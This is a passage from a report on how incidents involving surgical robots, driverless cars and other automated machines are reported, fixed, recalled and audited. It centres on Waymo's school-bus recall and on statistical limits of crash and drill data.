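Nobody knows how many events went unreported. If hospitals reported one injury in ten, the true rate would be over 800 per 100,000. In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (2013), Michol Cooper and colleagues compared the FDA's reports with news stories and court records, and found eight cases that companies had reported late, wrongly or not at all. These cases cannot give a rate, but they show that an injury can be the subject of a public lawsuit and still be missing from the database. Changes in reporting practice also affect the counts. The maker of the da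 Vinci robot began reporting more kinds of instrument fault in 2012, and its malfunction reports then rose sharply, so the rise does not show that the robots got worse.

Manufacturers can put many similar malfunctions into one summary report. FDA (2024) moved the number of events into a dedicated field of the form, and a researcher who counts reports but ignores that field will undercount events.

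### A sinus navigation system with added AI

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The surgeon moves the instruments, so TruDi is not a robot, but it can fail in the same way as the knee robot's tracking. In 2021, its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to TruDi.

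Reuters found eight reports of malfunctions or injuries from the roughly three years before the change. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one patient, the fluid that surrounds the brain leaked. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery, and both sued. One of the lawsuits alleges that the company had aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

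Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the AI and the injuries. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

Integra is right on the narrow point. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25, but if surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits also encourage people to report. Arterial injury is a known risk of sinus surgery even without a navigation system.

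The company behind TruDi is far better placed than the public to find out whether AI caused the strokes. It could publish the number of operations performed with each software version, and engineers could replay the logged positions from the injured patients' operations through the old and new software. If only the new version put the instrument in the wrong place, that would be strong evidence against the AI. Until someone does this, the reports justify investigating TruDi but are weak evidence that AI caused the strokes. Hospitals using the system should act before then, for example by having surgeons check the displayed position against a visible landmark before they work near an artery.

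### Crash counts without miles

Road data has the same weakness. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving an automated driving system (ADS) and 3,704 involving Level 2 driver assistance. The higher ADS count doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous. Companies must report many minor crashes for an ADS but only severe ones for Level 2, and there are vastly more Level 2 cars on the road, so neither number measures risk.

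*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order is useful for spotting incidents, but that comparing safety requires a separate design with a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. It adds that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. A carmaker whose vehicles send it data after every impact will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, so it will appear less safe.

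Suppose one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The first has four times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5 for the second. Even this comparison is uncertain because 10 crashes is a small number. Allowing for chance, the true rate per million miles could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.7 for the first company and from 2.4 to 9.2 for the second. If the second company also drives mostly at night in the city centre, those conditions may explain the difference, rather than its software.

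NHTSA has declined to collect mileage under the order. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a scorecard, and can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency is right that it doesn't need mileage to open a defect investigation, but it publishes the counts every month, and people will compare them anyway. California's DMV now requires mileage, so researchers should be able to calculate better rates for that state.

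News coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025 with the AI Incident Database, which draws on the media. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded no more than four incidents. The highest correlation between the two, allowing for delays of up to six months, was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The pattern of collisions changed at five points in the state's data, but only two of those changes appeared in the media data. Journalists cover the crashes that interest readers, so a month with little coverage may still have had many collisions.

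### Reports that nobody punishes

Mandatory reports mostly cover harm that has already happened, and the organisation writing them may face a fine. Aviation has a second channel for mistakes and near misses. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

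The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and drone operators send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. The FAA will normally not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

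| | Mandatory reports | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Usually the company or hospital | The person who made or saw the mistake |
| Typical event | Death, injury, crash or malfunction | Near miss, confusion or a broken procedure |
| Best use | Finding defects and enforcing the law | Learning why people make mistakes |
| Main weakness | The writer has a reason to reveal little | Nobody knows how many similar events went unreported |

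A confidential system would not have solved the Cruise problem, because a company should report a pedestrian's injury in full. But one of the 100 employees who knew about the dragging might have used such a system months earlier to report a car that had pulled over after a bump when it should have stayed still.

EU aviation law combines the two approaches. Staff must report listed occurrences, and their employer generally may not punish them for what they report unless they acted deliberately or with gross disregard for an obvious risk. A hospital or taxi company could give its own staff the same protection without waiting for a law. Remote assistants would be a good group to start with, because if an assistant approves a bad detour that causes no accident, the assistant has a strong reason not to report it and nobody else may notice.

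The protection should cover the reporter's account and identity, but leave the machine's log where a court can reach it.

### The case for fewer reports

Companies have wanted to cut back the federal crash-reporting order since it began in 2021. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping it. NHTSA shortened the order in April 2025 but kept it, and in May 2026 decided to leave that version unchanged.

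Supporters of fewer reports argue that engineers spend time on trivial bumps and that many minor reports hide the serious ones. NHTSA partly agrees. It no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless their information differs, or companies that had no crashes to file monthly reports. It also no longer requires reports for many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car and causes little damage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked NHTSA to relax the rules further by allowing five business days instead of five calendar days to report severe crashes. NHTSA refused because a company can file early if the deadline falls on a weekend.

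Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the order's survival, but objected that the new version excludes some crashes that companies used to report and does little about under-reporting. For example, companies no longer have to report a crash in which a Level 2 car leaves the road and needs towing if no airbag deploys, nobody goes to hospital and no pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Such a crash could be an early sign of a steering fault. Consumer Reports filed further comments in May 2026 and, like the Alliance, raised concerns about the order's definitions.

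The reporting burden does not seem heavy enough to justify deeper cuts to the requirements. NHTSA estimates 9,574 reports and updates a year at two hours each, or about 19,200 hours including setup, which is roughly ten full-time jobs spread over about 110 companies. The Alliance disputes the estimates, and reporting a complicated crash certainly takes longer than two hours. Even five times the estimated hours would be little work compared with developing a driving system. According to NHTSA, timely notice of crashes was limited and inconsistent across manufacturers before the order.

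The industry has a better argument against mandatory reports of near misses. Some commenters asked for them, but NHTSA rejected the idea because of the burden. Near misses are also hard to define, and a company that set its sensors to detect more of them would appear less safe. Confidential reports suit these events better because nobody has to count them.

Companies that fail to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and customer complaints for crashes that companies have missed, but it has declined to require independent verification, saying this would delay reports. The order expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation and has said it will review the 30-second window then.

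## Correcting faults and approving changes

Filing a report does not make the machine any safer. Someone still has to find out what went wrong, change it and establish that the change worked, often while passengers or patients are waiting. A sensible order is:

1. Contain the fault, by stopping the machine or keeping it away from the situations where the fault appears.
2. Preserve the logs, video and parts before anyone updates or repairs anything.
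3. Look for causes in the machine and in the organisation.
4. Choose a remedy, and test it on the original fault and on whatever else it might disturb.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Check in service that the fault has gone, and only then lift the restrictions.

In autumn 2025 Waymo did much of this when its cars were illegally passing school buses. It skipped the first step, and the cars kept passing them illegally after the fix.

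### A rule about not being in the way

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars often stopped, then set off again too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The cars' software already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and make the car drive on.

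| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | Waymo's first known case; a video from Atlanta, also of that date, shows a car driving round a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs it in stages |
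| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy was adequate |

After a single Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus, NHTSA reasoned that the fleet, which covered about two million miles a week, had probably done the same thing before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). When a company finds the first case of a fault, it should likewise assume that the fault has probably occurred before.

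### Six weeks without a restriction

From mid-September until the hotfix arrived, the cars kept driving while children travelled to and from school. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the city's school district dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

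Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo's reassurance was premature, but these five violations don't prove that the updates failed, because the rollout had only begun that day and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed a recall but kept the cars running. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

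There is a serious argument for that refusal, since if the cars stay in the depot, some of their passengers will travel with human drivers, who also illegally pass stopped school buses. Judging this argument requires comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers commit violations per stopped bus encountered. Waymo wrote in its recall report that it had reviewed the human rate, but it gave neither figure.

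Waymo handled a later fault in a better order, restricting its cars before it had a permanent fix. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company tightened its restrictions the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as cars slowing but not stopping for water that might be too deep to cross. NHTSA lists the interim remedy as stricter weather limits and updated maps while engineers worked on a permanent one. Waymo also suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

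Keeping cars away from school buses is harder than keeping them off freeways, because the buses go nearly everywhere. Still, Waymo could have tried a narrower restriction than the district's eight hours a day, such as routing cars away from known bus stops when buses were due.

### What to keep, and what the remote assistant saw

A good checklist for preserving evidence is NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the agency sent to Waymo on 3 December. For each incident, NHTSA wanted:

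- the exact software version;
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- video of any remote assistance;
- a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users;
- how Waymo first learned of the incident;
- whether Waymo took any vehicle out of service afterwards, and why.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and what criteria remote assistants used to decide whether a car could pass one.

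Less than six weeks later, a remote assistant got that decision wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There were no collisions. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

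The November hotfix may have worked as designed that morning, since nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to get out of the bus's way. Waymo had defined the defect by its cause, while NHTSA, in its request, defined the problem as any passing of a school bus with its stop arm extended. A company should use the car's behaviour to judge whether a problem is solved, because a child in the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move.

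The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators would learn little if they stopped at the assistant's mistake. They need to know what the assistant could see, since a flashing lamp can be dark in any single frame, and whether other cars driving past made the bus look inactive. They also need to examine the assistant's workload and the design, which let the car move after a single wrong answer. One possible remedy is to keep the car stationary if either the software or the assistant identifies the signals as on.

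The software fault also has organisational causes. Somebody approved the August release, and Waymo does not explain in its recall report why testing missed how the new predictions would interact with an existing feature. Unless somebody finds out why, the next release could have a similar fault.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo had installed the new software on all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November 2025, completing the recall before it filed the paperwork. A completion rate measures how many machines received a remedy, but doesn't show whether the remedy works.

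Austin's figures allowed a quick test of whether the fix had any effect. If it had none, the district should have kept recording about 1.5 violations a week, and the chance of two school weeks without a violation would have been about 5% (e⁻³). Telling a partial fix from a complete one takes longer. If the rate had fallen to 0.3 a week, it would take ten weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

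The district's count later rose to 24, according to The Independent. In December, after the rollout, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals. An official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". All the cars run much the same software, so a ticket doesn't change how they drive until engineers issue a new release, which can change every car at once. The NTSB added the March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

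In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for examining a remedy, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the remedy failed.

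The software fix may have sharply reduced the rate of Waymo's school bus incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The first known incident came eight weeks before the fix was complete, and if NHTSA's count runs to this autumn, it covers roughly 35 school weeks afterwards. Most incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by three-quarters. The total number of incidents would help in judging this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has marked it confidential. Even if the rate did fall that much, the fix did not eliminate the incidents.

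Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. At Austin's old rate, the 20 or so school weeks since then would have produced about 30 violations, so having no violations would be good evidence that later changes worked. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that many cases go unseen where buses have no enforcement cameras. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

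### Recalls, restrictions and groundings

In the United States, a car recall is a formal process in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect and provides a free remedy, which can be a software update that requires no garage visit. Waymo owned all the cars affected by its recall, so it did not have to write to customers. The filing still mattered because it put the defect and the remedy on the public record, and NHTSA could check the later incidents against it. If the remedy proves inadequate, the agency can press for a new or wider recall.

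California has measures short of taking away a permit. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when an empty car breaks a traffic law, whereas before they had nobody to ticket. The Department of Motor Vehicles can also send a "Preliminary Information Notice", which requires the company to submit information about matters such as violations or risky driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

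If a company's answers are poor, the California DMV can limit its fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate. For a fault like Waymo's, it could keep the cars off streets around schools and let the rest of the service continue. It may still revoke a permit for an "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define. The targeted limits are probably more useful, because a regulator will hesitate to act if its only penalty is closing a business.

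A medical device recall can mean removing the device or correcting it at the hospital. The FDA classes recalls by danger, with Class I the most serious, even though a Class I device carries the lowest risk. For the invented knee robot whose software could not detect a small shift in a tracking marker, the manufacturer could tell hospitals to stop using the robot until it had installed a patch, or to recheck a known point on the bone every few minutes. The second instruction keeps the robot in use but relies on a busy surgeon to remember the check. The FDA expects the company to check that hospitals received the notice and acted on it. In the EU, the manufacturer sends users a field safety notice.

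Aviation authorities can issue an airworthiness directive to order inspections, repairs or limits on flying, and can ground a whole model. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering the automatic system involved, while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, before the software was ready. The two crashes killed 346 people.

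The 2018 instructions to Boeing 737 MAX pilots contained the software fault poorly because they left it in place and relied on pilots to recognise it under extreme pressure. The FAA later grounded the model for 20 months. Before flying passengers again, US airlines had to install new software, train their pilots in simulators and make a test flight with each aircraft. The FAA can also stop a drone company from flying by suspending its certificate or exemption.

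### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that needs a new approval for every improvement may improve its product less often. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. It can then release those changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

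For the knee robot, the plan might allow the maker to retrain the model that finds the edges of the bone so that it also works on images from a newer scanner. The plan could require an error below 1 mm on 200 scans not used in its training, with no loss of accuracy on the older scanners. If the retrained model's error is 1.2 mm, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

It also could not use the plan to extend the robot from knees to hips. That would change the intended use, and the FDA has never judged whether the robot is safe for hips.

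The FDA reviews the test in advance but usually not each result, so the test must be hard to pass by luck. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker trains 20 bad models and tries each on the same 200 scans, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh scans for each. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but does not count changes that the maker specified at the first assessment as substantial.

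For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must renew the certificate every three years. Before each update, it must identify the vehicles concerned, confirm that the software is compatible, and determine whether the change affects anything the approval authority approved. New map icons would not affect the approval, but a change to when the car brakes for cyclists probably would, and the manufacturer would then have to go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number links the software in each car to its approval. If a wireless update fails halfway, the car must return to the old version or go into a safe state.

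The United States has no federal equivalent, so Waymo could install its hotfix without asking NHTSA first. California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation or different days of operation. Inside Global Tech warns that these changes can require extra test mileage and safety-case work, so companies will need to allow for the delay.

### Why retraining makes a new version

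Retraining a model to correct one fault can change its other answers, and nobody can list in advance which ones. An engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often trace what depends on it, but retraining adjusts many of the model's internal numbers at once. In a road vehicle, for example, the same numbers help the model recognise buses, cyclists and shadows.

Retraining a car's model can introduce dangerous new errors even when its average score improves. Suppose the old model gets 9,900 of 10,000 test scenes right and the retrained one gets 9,920. The retrained model may have corrected 80 old errors and introduced 60 new ones, which would make the car more dangerous if most of the new errors involve cyclists at night. The company has to compare the two versions scene by scene and look most closely at the scenes the old version handled correctly.

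A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out continuous learning on the road for regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must verify, validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. Waymo's August release illustrates why reassessment matters, because a change to the predictions gave an old feature a dangerous new effect. The company has not said whether the release involved retraining.

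NHTSA is planning tests of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and hopes to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. Companies could rerun such tests on every release. They should add scenarios from their past failures so that an update does not bring back an old fault.

### A quick fix or a full revalidation

Waymo took 18 days from deciding on the hotfix to finishing the rollout. If it had spent eight more weeks on testing with the cars still in service, Austin could have expected about 12 more violations, so a company in that position is right to hurry. If Waymo had taken the cars off the road at school-run hours, it would have lost fares, but it could have tested for those eight weeks with little added risk to children. It would also have had time to examine the remote assistants' part in the process.

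Releasing an update in stages catches some faults that testing misses, but rare faults can take a long time to appear. Suppose a company first updates 150 cars, and each meets two stopped school buses a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which takes ten school days. Replaying recorded encounters through the new software is faster, but it cannot show how a remote assistant will answer.

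Going back to the previous version is sometimes quicker and safer than writing a patch, because that version already has a record in service. The fault in Waymo's software appeared only with the August release, so restoring the old prediction method might have removed it, though the company would also have lost any improvements in that release. A rollback is a bad idea if the old version has a serious fault of its own or a known security hole.

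If a patch is the only option, it should make the machine more cautious and change as little as possible. Even caution can create risks. Waymo's remedy made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way, so its engineers needed to check that a car would not block an ambulance. The company should treat a patch as provisional and set a date by which it must either pass the full set of tests or be removed.

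Faults in surgical robots and parcel drones seldom justify releasing a fix before full testing. A surgeon can usually operate by hand and a van can deliver the parcel, so the machine can stay out of service until the tests are done.

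## Testing whether the safeguards work

For each safeguard, an auditor should check whether a procedure exists, whether staff follow it, and whether following it reduces harm. For example, a rule may require remote assistants to look for flashing lights before they let a car pass a school bus. The auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading it, but has to watch assistants work or replay their past answers to find out whether they follow it. Even if they do, the rule may fail to protect children because the video may be too poor to show the lights.

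In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days at a site, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry consortium's best practice for remote assistance. About two months later, the assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer that sent a car past a stopped school bus in Austin. One wrong answer doesn't discredit the audit, but Waymo's announcement gives no figure for how often assistants answer wrongly. The announcement is evidence that Waymo had procedures and that staff followed them, but it tells us very little about harm.

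### The audit in order

The auditor should choose which trips or operations to check in the logs, because the company would probably pick tidy ones. If 2% of trips contain a breach of procedure, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor then adds every trip with an override, an unexplained stop or a gap in the record. For each case, the auditor writes a timeline from the raw entries before reading the company's account, then compares the two. The fingerprint that closes the log should match the copy held outside the company.

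The sample has to cover every place where people do the work. About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo does not say in its announcement which site the auditors visited.

The auditor should run drills without warning the staff on duty, but a senior person must know about each drill and be able to call it off. The auditor can cut the data link to a shuttle on a closed road or to a drone over an empty field, or knock a tracking marker out of place while a surgical robot mills a plastic knee. The auditor then measures how long the machine takes to become safe after the fault starts, and compares that with the time the safety case allows.

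Part of the case for unannounced inspections comes from medicine. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland (a different company from TÜV SÜD) made eight visits to the French breast-implant maker PIP, all announced in advance. PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone, but TÜV Rheinland never examined the implants or the purchasing records. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit device makers without warning at least once every five years.

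The auditor should test remote assistance separately, by mixing questions with known answers into the assistants' normal work. The auditor should also test how the car responds when an assistant gives a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His staff doubt this because of the Austin bus incident.

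Markey's staff also collected average one-way delays between cars and assistants, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. An auditor should measure the delay at the busiest hour, since slow cases can be missed in an average. But an extra tenth of a second matters much less than a wrong answer when a car has already stopped to request help.

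An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing the company's internal list with outside records, such as police notices, complaints and bus-camera footage. Suppose the company lists 40 incidents, outside records list 25, and 20 appear on both. The company recorded 20 of the 25 incidents known to outsiders, or 80%. If it records 80% of all incidents, the true total is 40/0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 45, so about five incidents are on neither. The real number is probably higher, because serious incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the company's record look more complete than it is.

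The comparison should include events the company is not required to report. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it had one media report and none from Waymo. The federal crash order does not cover illegally passing a school bus unless a crash results, so Waymo could have met its reporting duties without reporting the incident.

The auditor should interview front-line staff, including the night shift, without a manager present. The auditor should ask about particular events rather than the rules, because anyone can recite the rules. For example, the auditor could ask when someone last stopped a machine and what happened next, or when they wanted to stop one but decided against it, and then look up those events in the logs. Even if a controller describes an emergency stop confidently, the auditor should ask them to show where the button is.

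An auditor can test the safeguards by tracing one hazard. For the driverless shuttle described earlier, this might be the loss of its data link near the tram crossing. The company's safety case assumes that a failing link stops sending messages. The auditor finds in the logs that some messages have instead arrived late, and that engineers added a check of each message's time stamp. The auditor then reads the software version of a shuttle in the depot to see whether it includes this check. On a closed road, an engineer delays the messages to that shuttle by three seconds, and the auditor measures how far it travels. If the shuttle missed the update because it was in the workshop that day, it may keep driving even though every document is in order.

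### What a run of clean drills proves

If each drill has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1−*p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean drills, the limit is just under 1%. A failure raises the number of drills needed:

| Failures | Drills to support a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
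|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 63 | 630 | 6,300 |

The company should set the number of drills before it starts, so that it can't stop as soon as the figures look good. If it changes the software or the procedure after a failure, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested the old version.

The formula also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies, including the hard ones. Suppose 95% of real link losses happen in good conditions and 5% happen in a storm or to several machines at once. If all 300 drills took place in good conditions, they support a failure rate below 1% for the easy cases but provide no evidence about the hard ones. Staff could fail in every hard case, which would make the overall failure rate nearly 6%. Sixty drills in hard conditions without a failure would lower the limit for those cases to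 5% and the overall limit to about 1.2%.

Repeating drills with the same people causes a similar problem. If ten controllers do 30 drills each, and success depends mostly on who is on duty, the company has in effect tested only ten people. Even if all ten succeed, about a quarter of all controllers could still be unable to do the job. People also improve with practice, as drivers did in the takeover experiments, so the auditor should look separately at each controller's first attempt.

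### Why crash rates need so many miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

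Estimating a driverless fleet's death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles to occur. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) points out that the 96 million miles Waymo had then driven were too few to learn much about deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 35% chance of no deaths over that distance.

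Waymo's cars have since driven almost 275 million miles. But Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate result on deaths. Injuries are much more common, so Waymo can gather useful evidence on them far sooner.

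Hospitals have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The FDA's data contain about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 robotic operations. To show that its robot did better, a hospital would need around 3,600 operations without an injury, which would take 18 years at 200 a year. Hospitals therefore have to pool their results, and a single hospital will learn more from drills than from its own injury record.

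### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Two recent comparisons cover Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo produced one and last updated it in a post dated 24 September 2026. The other is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
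| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same, without Atlanta |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years |
| All injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to police |

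This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* objects that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company highlights. Waymo replies that the papers passed peer review and that researchers can download the raw data. The close agreement with IIHS on injuries answers the objection better than peer review or access to the data does.

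The exact percentages are less certain. Waymo's 95% comes from about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

The 82% reduction depends partly on an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers that nobody reports to police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. IIHS had to judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash, and decided that only 22% of 736 crashes, which involved driverless and supervised vehicles from several companies, were serious enough. Its results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where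 the sample was small.

Critics can fairly object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This is a harder comparison because it excludes older cars, but it still includes drunk drivers.

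An auditor should also check what the comparisons leave out:

- Waymo's figures exclude freeways, which account for about a quarter of human driving, according to Gizmodo.
- They do not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.
- They combine every software version, so a bad release could disappear into the average.
- They count crashes, so the illegal passes of school buses do not appear at all.

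A fair comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers uses the rate of crashed vehicles, because a company counts each of its own cars that crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make a driverless fleet look about 70% worse than it is.

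Outsiders cannot do this calculation for other companies. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox but had no mileage for either. It wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled.

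### Leading and lagging indicators

Because crashes and injuries are rare, an auditor also needs leading indicators, which measure precursors of harm. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from a British transport research company, recommends combining them with lagging indicators such as collision rates. Leading indicators produce much more data, but TRL cautions that nobody has yet established how closely they track risk. These would suit the machines in the earlier examples:

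| Machine | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Bone-milling robot | Registration checks more than 1 mm out, per 100 operations | Injuries and unplanned conversions, per 100 operations |
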